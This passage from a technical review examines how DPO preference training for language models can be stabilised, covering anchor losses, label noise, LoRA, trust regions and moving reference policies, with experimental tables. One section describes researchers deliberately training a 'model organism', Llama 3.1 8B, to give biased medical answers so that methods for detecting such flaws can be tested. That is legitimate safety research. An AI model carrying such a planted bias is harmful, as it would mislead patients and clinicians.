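The clearest evidence for an anchor comes from reasoning tasks. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that reached a wrong one, and trained the model on these pairs with a beta of 0.1 and a per-token anchor with a $\lambda$ of 1. The trained model then wrote new solutions for another round. They did much the same with science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH).

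| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with anchor, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with anchor, final round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Preference training still needed an anchor when SFT came first. DPO after SFT reached 60.3% on GSM8K, while anchored DPO reached 73.1% with or without SFT first. SFT alone was not enough either, because it raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, as expected when the two have similar gradients.

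On GSM8K, the chosen solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it with the anchor, while the margin grew in both cases. On MATH, the chosen solutions became slightly more likely even under plain DPO, but accuracy still did not improve, so lost probability can't be the whole explanation there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests another explanation, that DPO can teach a model to tell good reasoning from bad without teaching it to produce good reasoning.

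Pang and colleagues tested the anchor on tasks with clear right answers. The model itself generated both responses in each pair, so both were already fairly likely. They say it is unclear whether the anchor is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere.

In general chat the gains are much smaller. Liu and colleagues added an anchor to the DPO training of two Zephyr models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, and kept the other settings the same. The chosen responses kept a notably higher probability than under plain DPO. GPT-4 preferred the anchored model's answers to the DPO model's in 56% of comparisons for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each test used 150 prompts, so the standard error is about four points and neither result is decisive. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5%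 for the Gemma model.

The difference between the domains makes sense, because displacement does little harm when a prompt has many good answers. *AIPO* (2024) found that a variant of DPO kept improving while the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, but it still added a per-token anchor as a precaution against instability.

Meta used an anchor with a $\lambda$ of 0.2 for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the anchor helped the model keep its format and stopped the chosen responses from losing probability. Meta also removed special formatting tokens from the DPO loss, on the theory that the loss tries to both raise and lower the probability of tokens that appear in both responses. Since Llama 3 used both changes, its good results don't show how much the anchor contributed.

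A higher chosen probability does not guarantee better behaviour, as the anchored runs in *DeLoop* and the refusal experiment showed.

### The anchor as pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Liu and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for the anchor. They start from a policy that must do well against an adversary, who picks the reward function:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r) \Big\}.$$

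Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward function fits the preference pairs, $\eta$ is a positive weight, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline, which in the paper's experiments is the distribution of chosen responses. The adversary has to fit the labels reasonably well but otherwise gives the policy as little reward as possible. If no pair covers a response, the adversary can give it a low reward without fitting the data any worse, so the policy gains nothing by shifting probability towards that response.

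This looks hard to compute, but two steps turn it into a simple loss. Under suitable conditions one can swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the familiar one, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the reward terms reduce to

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y)\big].$$

Substituting $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ cancels $Z$, as in the derivation of DPO. The fit to the labels becomes the DPO loss, and the remaining term is, up to a constant, $-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\log\pi(y \mid x)]$, a supervised loss with $\lambda = \eta\beta$.

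Liu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the gap in true reward between the resulting policy and any well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. Roughly, a policy is well covered if a reward function that is accurate on the data can't be badly wrong on that policy's responses. This is a much weaker requirement than covering every possible response.

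The theorem's other assumptions are stronger. The labels must follow Bradley–Terry for some bounded true reward, the set of candidate reward functions must contain that reward and have a convenient shape, and training must find the exact optimum. Randomly flipped labels generally break the Bradley–Terry assumption. If a judge consistently favours long answers, the "true" reward includes that bias.

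The bound is also loose. It grows with $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. With 60,000 pairs and a reward range of 5, the formula allows a shortfall of at least 55, although no policy can fall short by more than 5. The proof gives a good reason to expect that an anchor helps, but a developer can't use it to predict how much protection to expect or to choose $\lambda$.

### Removing the anchor from an agent

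In an ablation in *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) found that training improved the models with the anchor but damaged them without it. They were training the models to use software tools, starting with SFT on an expert's actions. After SFT, the model proposed four actions at each step of the expert's record. The most likely wrong action became the rejected response, and the expert's action was the chosen one.

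They first prove that the anchor and DPO agree at the start of training. Treat the action as a single choice with one logit per option. Let $q$ be the expert's distribution over actions, and suppose the rejected action is a random sample from the reference policy. The margin starts at zero, so each pair pushes the expert action's logit up by $\beta/2$ and the rejected action's logit down by the same amount. On average the two gradients are

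$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q,$$

which point in the same direction. Suppose the reference policy gives the expert's action 50%, one wrong action 40% and another 10%. Both losses then push the three logits in the proportions +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1.

The actual method always picks the likeliest wrong action it sampled. If that is always the 40% action, DPO pushes in the proportions +1, −1 and 0. The directions are no longer identical, but Chen and Yuille prove that a small enough step still moves the policy towards the expert.

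This result shows that the anchor does no harm at the start of training, but not why a model would need it. If the two terms always pushed the model in the same direction, the anchor would only strengthen the push. The need arises later in training, or in longer responses that share weights, neither of which the proposition covers. The ablation is more informative. The table gives its accuracy results on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, averaged over three random seeds.

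| Training | Qwen3.5 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only, with the same varied formats | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| Full method | 90.9% | 76.5% |
| Full method without the anchor | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full method without the initial SFT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Preference training without the anchor left both models about ten points worse than SFT alone, while training with it improved them. Missing the anchor's extra imitation training can't by itself explain the drop, because the SFT-only models also lacked it and scored higher.

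The last row shows a genuine collapse in format. A parser rejected every output, although the untrained Qwen model had scored 45.2%. By Chen and Yuille's description, this run still had the anchor in its loss, so the anchor did not make up for the lack of a sound starting point. It may have failed to prevent the collapse because the method skips any step at which the model proposes no valid wrong action, and the anchor uses only the remaining steps. A model that can't yet write valid actions would then get almost no anchoring.

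### Wrong labels turn the anchor against the model

The anchor term trains the model to imitate whichever response is labelled "chosen". Suppose many similar prompts each have a good answer A and a bad answer B, and the reference policy assigns each answer a probability of 25%. Everyone prefers A, but 20% of the labels are flipped and the model has no way to identify them.

SFT on the chosen responses reproduces their frequencies, so it gives A 80% and B 20%. DPO with a beta of 0.1 makes A about a million times as likely as B but leaves their overall level free. With both losses, the probability of other text goes to zero, and the log-ratio $h$ of A to B settles where

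$$\beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta h) - 0.8\big] + \lambda\,\big[\sigma(h) - 0.8\big] = 0.$$

| Lambda | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not determined | About a millionth of A's |
| 0.01 | 99.9997% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 17.4% |

Here, a light anchor fixes the level, which the flipped labels could not do, with almost no loss of quality. A heavy anchor makes the model give the bad answer about one time in six.

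If the model can instead memorise individual pairs, even a light anchor teaches it to write out the bad answer in full on one prompt in five, whereas DPO alone would only raise that answer's probability relative to the good one's. This is harmless when both responses are acceptable refusals, but when the wrongly chosen response is empty, looping or malformed, the anchor trains the model to produce the output it should prevent.

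Pang and colleagues had some noise of this kind in their ARC-Challenge data. The questions usually have four options, so a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the right answer by luck and become a chosen response. Accuracy improved anyway, and they describe the method as apparently robust to the problem, but they did not measure how many chosen solutions were faulty or test the effect of varying that number.

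One remedy is to anchor on text that doesn't depend on the noisy labels. SLiC-HF's supervised term can do this by using responses from the SFT dataset. Liu and colleagues' theory also permits other baselines, such as the initial model's own responses, if the data cover them. Such an anchor would protect the chosen responses only indirectly. None of these groups deliberately flipped labels to test which anchor works best under noise.

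### A steady chosen response and a 30-point loss

Even with clean labels, the anchor protects only the kind of text it trains on. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes a test with Qwen3.5-4B, using questions about American companies' financial filings. In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the two responses were the same tool call except that the rejected one named the wrong tool. Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ were 0.5, and both losses used log-probabilities per token. Eight runs with different seeds each lasted 180 steps.

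The anchor seems to have kept the chosen responses likely, as intended. Their probability per token ended almost where it began, while that of the rejected responses fell by a factor of about a million. That fall accounted for at least 96% of the margin, which reached about 7. The results for the model's abilities, tested on 160 items per task, were more mixed.

| Task | In the preference data? | Before | After | Change (points) |
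|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | No | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 |
| Write a tool call | Yes | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | No | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 |

Under the plan, which was fixed before six of the eight runs, a task counted as preserved if its change was reliably within five points. Extraction met this criterion, the tool calls narrowly missed it, and sorting missed it in every run, with final accuracies from 49% to 77%.

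Sorting had already lost more than eight points by step 20, and it reached its low of 59% when the margin was about 3. By then nearly 20% of the outputs used no valid category, mostly because the model invented labels in the right style out of words from the query. That share later fell to 11%, so a developer who looked only at the final model would have missed the worst of the format failure. Meanwhile, the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 15% at step 20 to 26% at the end.

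The log-probability of the correct test answers was less stable than that of the chosen responses. Measured per token on the unquantised model, it fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting. A steady chosen log-probability on the training pairs is therefore little evidence that other kinds of output are stable. The paper suggests that sorting suffered most because a bare label is so unlike the long answers that dominate the training data, but it notes that three tasks are too few to establish this.

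The study also came close to reporting a collapse that had not happened. At a margin of about 3, a strict scorer put extraction accuracy at 62%. The model had begun to write section names such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". A scorer that accepted both forms gave 99%. (For a program that needs the exact string, of course, the change would still be a real fault.)

The main gap is that no run left out the anchor, so it is unknown whether the anchor kept the chosen responses steady or whether sorting would have lost more without it. Sorting might have lost less, because the anchor trains the model to write long analytical answers and may have helped draw it away from one-label replies.

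### How strong, and together or in turns?

Published values of $\lambda$ look similar but correspond to very different anchor strengths, because the anchor's strength also depends on $\beta$ and on whether each loss averages over tokens. A better comparison is the ratio of the anchor's gradient to DPO's at the start of training, both taken with respect to the chosen response's log-probability.

| Source | Lambda | Anchor's push relative to DPO's |
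|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.005 times beta | 0.01 |
| Pang and colleagues | 1, per token | 0.1 for a 200-token response |
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | 0.5, with both losses per token | 2 |
| Chen and Yuille | 0.5 | 125 in the setting of their proposition |

These ratios span four orders of magnitude and rise during training, so copying an anchor weight from another project is risky. In Pang and colleagues' setting, the anchor's push on a 200-token response exceeds DPO's once the margin passes about 2.9. Pang and colleagues tried four weights between 0.25 and 2. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers, reports testing 0.5 and 1 and choosing 1. With noisy labels, the example above suggests starting with a low weight.

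Some researchers think that the two losses should not share a step at all. Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), in *LOOKALIKE*, argue that a joint loss suffers from conflicting gradients. For a single pair one can say exactly when this happens. DPO moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$ and the anchor moves them along $g_w$, so the two conflict when

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l < 0.$$

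This is also the condition under which plain DPO makes the chosen response less likely. On a single pair, the anchor opposes DPO only when there is displacement to prevent, so some conflict between the two is a sign that the anchor is working.

Parikh and colleagues instead alternate between SFT and DPO, switching after each batch or epoch. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a plausible wrong option for a maths question from a description of the student's mistake, and describes the mistake behind a given wrong option. After a few epochs of plain DPO, the descriptions had grown longer and less like the teachers'. The table shows results averaged over five splits of 1,434 questions. The rejected responses in "written" pairs are wrong options and mistakes recorded by teachers, and those in "mined" pairs are the model's own errors.

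| Training | Options, written pairs | Mistakes, written pairs | Options, mined pairs | Mistakes, mined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 54.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 47.8% | 52.7% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| DPO with anchor | 49.1% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Alternating by batch | 49.7% | 55.7% | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| Alternating by epoch | 51.4% | 57.0% | 51.6% | 56.6% |

Alternating SFT and DPO steps scored highest in every column, by as much as 7.5 points over the joint loss, so it is worth trying. But conflict between the two losses is a doubtful explanation for the gain. When the steps are small, an SFT step followed by a DPO step changes the weights in almost the same way as one step on the sum of the losses. Gradients that cancel within a batch would therefore also largely cancel across two neighbouring batches.

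A simpler explanation is that alternating gives SFT more weight. Parikh and colleagues' joint loss multiplies the supervised term by both $\beta$ and $\lambda$, which can make it very small, whereas an SFT batch applies that term at full strength. A joint loss with a larger $\lambda$ might have worked equally well. Alternating by epoch differs more from a joint loss than alternating by batch does, because the model can change a lot under DPO before SFT pulls it back.

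## Does low-rank adaptation act as a trust region?

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a model with an anchor term still lost 30 points on a task outside its preference pairs. A trust region, which limits change across the model's whole output distribution, would protect such tasks too. The model was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers use mainly to save memory. Some researchers have suggested that LoRA also acts as a trust region, because it leaves most of the model frozen.

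### What a trust region limits

A trust region is a bound on how far training may move the model's output distribution. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the movement by total variation,

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The new policy stays inside the trust region if, after every possible piece of preceding text, its next-token distribution is within a total variation $\delta$ of the old one. A limit on KL divergence also works, because the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence.

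In the earlier three-response example, the total variation distance from the reference policy is 0.47 for the trained policy that made both the chosen and rejected responses unlikely, and 0.20 for the policy that made the chosen response more likely. A trust region with $\delta = 0.25$ would exclude the first policy and allow the second.

DPO's beta cannot do this. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two labelled responses, so it is the same for both policies at every value of beta.

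### A heavier penalty on rare responses

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty behind DPO is too weak. Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy would produce once in a million samples. The KL divergence is only about 6.2. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.62, so this shift increases the training objective if a faulty reward model overrates that response by 1.3.

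The chi-squared divergence punishes such moves much more severely. With $t$ for a response's probability divided by its reference probability, it is

$$D_{\chi^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(t-1)^2.$$

For the same policy this comes to about 125,000. If we add it to the KL penalty and set the derivative of the objective to zero, the reward becomes $\beta(t + \log t)$ plus a constant. DPO's reward has $\log t$ in place of $t + \log t$, so chi-squared preference optimisation needs only a one-line change to DPO.

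The extra $t$ matters most for responses that have gained probability. Suppose one response has a reward $10\beta$ higher than another whose probability has not changed. The first response's probability grows by a factor of about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone, but by a factor of 8.8 when the chi-squared penalty is added.

The new loss can also tell the two trained policies apart:

| Policy | Total variation from reference | DPO loss | Chi-squared loss |
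|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Both responses fall | 0.47 | 0.489 | 0.485 |
| Chosen response rises | 0.20 | 0.489 | 0.429 |

Huang and colleagues prove that the method reduces over-optimisation. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy we hope to match, instead of every policy that training might produce. But the change does not remove the degenerate solutions for a single pair. When both responses are very unlikely, $t$ is close to zero and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. The extreme policy from the earlier example, which gives the chosen response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one $10^{-12}$, has a loss of 0.123 under both methods.

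### What LoRA trains

LoRA limits the weights and not the outputs. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, it keeps $W$ frozen and uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. The rank $r$ is small, often between 1 and 64. A matrix with $d = 4{,}096$ has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$, or one 256th as many.

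There are good reasons to expect some restraint from this. The correction can change the matrix's output in at most $r$ directions, and it has no effect on an input that is perpendicular to every row of $A$. At rank 8, that leaves 4,088 of the 4,096 input dimensions untouched. Developers also often apply LoRA to only some of the matrices. And because $B$ starts at zero, the model starts out unchanged and the first step can alter only $B$. (Full fine-tuning starts from an unchanged model too, so this gives LoRA a gentle start but no lasting limit.)

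Studies of supervised training partly support the idea. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA generally learned less of the new subject but kept more of the model's other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it is applied to all layers and uses a learning rate about ten times higher. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. If so, low rank does little to constrain a model trained on a preference dataset of typical size.

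### A rank-one update can reverse an answer

Rank counts the directions in which a matrix changes, but puts no limit on the size of the change. Take a layer that turns a two-number summary of the text into logits for two tokens, and add a correction of rank one, with $\alpha/r = 1$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix}-4\\ 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-4 & 0\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

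For the input (1, 0), the update changes the logits from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The first token's probability drops from 98% to 2%, a total variation distance of 0.96. If we multiply $B$ by ten, the probability falls to about $10^{-33}$, though the update still has rank one.

The input (0, 1) is perpendicular to $A$, so its output stays the same. But for the input (1, 1), which only partly overlaps with $A$, the output goes from an even split to 99.97% for the second token. Real contexts overlap considerably: Razin and colleagues found that nearly all the dot products between hidden embeddings in their data were positive. A single direction can therefore affect many prompts outside the training pairs.

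*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) proves that LoRA's expected error on new data grows with rank once the rank exceeds what the task needs, and small text classifiers showed the same pattern. The proof assumes a cap on the product of the sizes of $A$ and $B$ as well as on the rank, because limiting rank alone does not limit size. Ordinary LoRA training does not cap that product.

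### Removing the KL penalty

The suggestion that LoRA regularises preference training goes back at least to Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning method, which samples responses from the model and scores them with a reward model. They trained LLaMA 7B with rank-8 adapters on its attention matrices and compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

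| Training | Win rate | Share of stated facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 37.0% | 39.7% |
| PPO, full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% |
| PPO, LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% |
| PPO, LoRA, no KL penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% |

Dropping the KL penalty did no harm, and Sun and colleagues conjectured that LoRA was already keeping the model close to its starting point. Their other measurements make this doubtful. KL divergence rose steadily in every run, and after 180 steps it was six times as high without the penalty as with the standard penalty. Win rates were best at a KL divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token and dropped beyond that. When the researchers rewarded the model for increasing its KL divergence, LoRA did not keep it out of the region where its reward levelled off or declined.

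PPO also clips each update, so the run without a KL penalty still had another limit. The researchers lacked the hardware to repeat the test with full fine-tuning, which they call a major caveat. The fully fine-tuned model in the table was another group's released checkpoint, trained for less than half as many steps. It also wrote longer answers, which contained more claims that could be wrong.

### DPO can collapse under LoRA

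Several of the failures described so far happened with LoRA, including the chosen responses that kept losing probability in Pipano and colleagues' experiment and the decline after a few epochs in Barla and colleagues'. The clearest case of broken text is in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026).

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can test methods for finding it. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, for instance by favouring aggressive treatment for young patients. They used rank-16 LoRA, a beta of 0.05 and about 2,000 synthetic questions for each bias. The responses in the training pairs contained only an answer choice, but the test asked the model to reason before answering, so it depended heavily on text that the pairs did not cover.

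The table gives the percentage of test responses that contained no readable answer, averaged over several learning rates and numbers of epochs. The anchor had a $\lambda$ of 0.5. The chat pairs came from Olmo 3's preference data, and there were as many of them as medical pairs.

| Bias | DPO alone | With anchor | With chat pairs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 43.3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
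| Race | 70.3% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Gender | 18.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the age and race biases, DPO alone produced models that repeated a single token or stopped after a few words when the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$ or higher. At $1$–$2 \times 10^{-5}$, fewer than 8% of responses were unreadable, but the models did not learn the bias. Low-rank adaptation evidently did not prevent collapse. The benefit of the chat pairs fits the earlier theory, since they bring more of the model's possible outputs into the loss. However, the pairs also made the model's reasoning pick up the formatting of the chat data.

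### Rank, learning rate and number of steps

The rank was 16 in all of those runs, and the learning rate determined whether the model produced clean text or loops. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each trained weight moves by roughly the learning rate or less at every step. Over a thousand steps, an entry of $B$ that starts at zero can therefore reach about 0.0005 at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 0.05 at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The correction $BA$ can then be a hundred times larger at the same rank, even if $A$ hardly changes.

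Training for more steps has a similar effect. The KL divergence in Sun and colleagues' runs kept growing, although the rank stayed the same. The scaling constant $\alpha$ matters too. They set it to 64, and reducing it to 1 lowered the win rate by about six points.

Wang and colleagues scaled the LoRA update after training by multiplying $\alpha$ by a factor $q$ between 0 and 1. This changes the update's size but not its directions, and is the same as averaging the trained model with the original. In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers, which was the behaviour the researchers wanted, was about the same at a $q$ of 0.8 as at 1 and fell below their threshold only at 0.6 or less. As $q$ decreased, accuracy on general medical questions recovered from 82% of the original model's level to 97%. The size of the update therefore accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

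Rank had less effect in a DPO experiment by Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues (*LoRTA*, 2024). They trained Llama 2 7B with a beta of 0.1, using either ordinary rank-1 LoRA, with 524,000 trainable parameters, or their own compressed version, with about 4,000. The losses on held-out pairs were 0.44 and 0.43, and scores on a chat test were also similar. Higher ranks gave no consistent improvement. If every held-out pair had a loss of 0.43, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability would have grown about 500-fold, so 4,000 trainable parameters are enough to change a model substantially. The experiment did not measure KL divergence or count broken outputs.

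One weight update can have a higher rank than another and still be smaller. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with six losses, always with rank-32 LoRA. They computed the effective rank of each update, which counts the directions that contribute substantially to it. The effective rank was 24.5 for DPO and about 16 for SFT, yet DPO's update was 13 times smaller. The original model solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems, the DPO model 93.5% and the SFT model about 88%, so DPO avoided most of the loss of accuracy that SFT caused.

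DPO's small update could be due to its loss, its lower learning rate or its use of far fewer examples, and these causes can't be separated. The learning rate was ten times lower because training diverged at higher rates. In the SFT runs, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the size of the update about threefold, so the lower rate may explain part of the 13-fold difference.

Nikolich and colleagues also found that the random starting values of $A$ largely determine which inputs a LoRA update responds to. In two SFT runs with different seeds, the main output directions were almost identical (similarity 0.99), but the main input directions were nearly unrelated (0.07). The two models still behaved alike. This weakens the argument that LoRA protects other contexts because its update responds to only a few input dimensions, since a random direction is unlikely to be perpendicular to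 those contexts.

None of these studies ran DPO both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, so LoRA may still make collapse less likely, and the results on forgetting make some benefit plausible. But LoRA is not a trust region, because it does not bound the change in outputs. A developer who uses it still has to choose the learning rate and stopping point as carefully as they would without it.

### Moving the reference policy

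Some methods change the reference policy during training. One is TR-DPO, short for "trust region" DPO, from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). Its soft version moves the reference policy's weights a fraction of the way towards the trained policy's after every step. Its hard version replaces the reference policy with a copy of the trained policy at regular intervals.

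Replacing the reference policy during training loosens the tie to the original model, because each replacement resets the margin to zero and returns the DPO gradient to full strength. In the earlier calculation for a single pair with a beta of 0.1, the log-ratio $h$ reaches 46 at time 10,000. With a replacement every 100 units of time, each interval adds 4.4, and the total reaches 443. The trust region moves with the model, so it sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move from the original.

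Resetting the reference model may help because it makes the DPO loss steep again. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that this loss becomes flat once the margin is large. If the probabilities of both responses have begun to fall by then, the loss does little to reverse the fall. This hypothesis fits their results on the toy problem with 27 sequences that Rafailov and colleagues used. Over 100 random seeds, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of such sequences.

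With Pythia 2.8B on dialogue, TR-DPO models moved further from the SFT model than DPO models, but gave better answers at the same KL divergence. Distance from the SFT model is evidently not harmful in itself. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 8B model had a length-corrected win rate of about 27.5% with TR-DPO and 18.2% with DPO, though the DPO figure came from another group's paper.

Frequent updates can also do a lot of damage. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia 2.8B model whose reference policy moved 80% of the way at each step lost 75% of comparisons with plain DPO and won 19%. At 60%, it won slightly more than it lost. The Llama 3 model did well at 80%, so the safe speed depends on the model and data. Even at the recommended settings, some of the larger Pythia models lost to plain DPO more often than they beat it.

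### An implicit region that covers only the candidates

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) describes another kind of implicit trust region. The "anchor" in the name, Anchored Direct Preference Optimization, is a reference policy, not a supervised loss. The method compares the log-ratios of a set of candidate responses and fits them to soft target probabilities. With two candidates, the loss is the soft-label DPO loss from earlier, with a temperature $\tau$ in place of $1/\beta$. The implicit trust region is the bowl shape of the loss near the target. The bowl gets steeper as $\tau$ decreases.

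ADPO's loss constrains only the candidates' probabilities relative to one another, so it does not change if all their log-probabilities fall by the same amount. Wang counts this as an advantage because it cancels biases that affect every candidate equally, but it also lets a chosen and a rejected response become unlikely together.

The experiments can't show whether this happens. They used small networks, with at most about 260,000 parameters, that chose among four items, so probability could not move to any other text. Under heavy noise, the probability of the best item was 0.73 with ADPO and 0.38 with the baseline, but the baseline had no reference policy, unlike ordinary DPO. Updating the reference policy every five epochs raised the result from 0.70 to 0.78 under heavy noise, but made almost no difference when the test data differed from the training data.

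### Adding a KL penalty

One could also add a KL penalty directly to the loss. Wang and colleagues tried this with SFT after noticing that their DPO models had kept more medical knowledge than their SFT models. They suspected that DPO's built-in tie to the reference policy was responsible, in which case a KL penalty should have given SFT the same benefit.

Adding the penalty to SFT did not reproduce DPO's advantage in preserving medical accuracy. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the share of the original model's accuracy that SFT preserved changed by between −0.9 and +1.5 percentage points across the three biases, whereas DPO had preserved 9 to 12 points more than SFT. SFT did install the bias more reliably with the penalty, succeeding in 9 of 24 runs instead of 5. The averages cover only the successful runs, as few as one per bias, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

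The penalty also covered only the tokens of the training responses, which were bare answers. At those positions it could restrain the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including unlabelled ones, but it did not measure changes in the model's longer reasoning. The experiment provides little evidence about a penalty computed on the model's own samples or one added to DPO.

### What carries over from online reinforcement learning

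Most recent work on trust regions concerns online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new responses and receiving scores for them. PPO limits each update by the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Qi and colleagues show why this ratio is a poor measure of movement:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Change in implicit reward at a beta of 0.1 |
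|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | +0.46 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.02 |

PPO would block the first change and allow the second, even though the second moves 19 times as much probability. The last column applies the same comparison to DPO. DPO's implicit reward is also built from ratios, so a small margin does not mean that the model has changed little. Qi and colleagues replace PPO's rule with a limit on the total variation or KL divergence at each token, which made online training more stable.

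Qi and colleagues' method drops a token's update once the token has moved too far, which prevents further movement but does not bring the token back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a smooth penalty that weakens the update as the token approaches the boundary and reverses it beyond that point. Plain DPO has neither mechanism, and its push never reverses for a pair with a hard label. IPO's push reverses when the margin between the two responses passes a limit, but this does not constrain the overall level of their probabilities.

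They also argue against the chi-squared divergence, which divides each squared change in probability by the old probability. A shift of 0.01 therefore adds 5,000 times as much to the divergence for a token that started at 0.0001 as for one that started at 0.5. In online training, this penalty holds back rare tokens that may be worth exploring. Huang and colleagues want this heavy penalty, probably because they work with fixed pairs. An online method can try a rare response and get a score for it. Training on fixed pairs provides no new scores to correct a mistake, so caution about rare responses makes more sense there.

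Trust-region guarantees do not carry over to DPO because they apply to responses sampled from the policy that the update starts from, whereas many preference pairs come from people or other models. A developer could still measure the total variation from the reference policy at every position in the stored responses. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens there. Penalising this variation would restrain unlabelled tokens, which DPO ignores, but extending the penalty to other prompts and the model's own continuations would require fresh samples.

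## Do these defences beat well-tuned plain training and better data?

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that propose a new method and compare it with DPO. The new method often gets more tuning than DPO, and sometimes better data. A fair test would tune plain DPO just as carefully and also check whether cleaner or fresher pairs help as much as a new loss.

### Twenty losses on one small model

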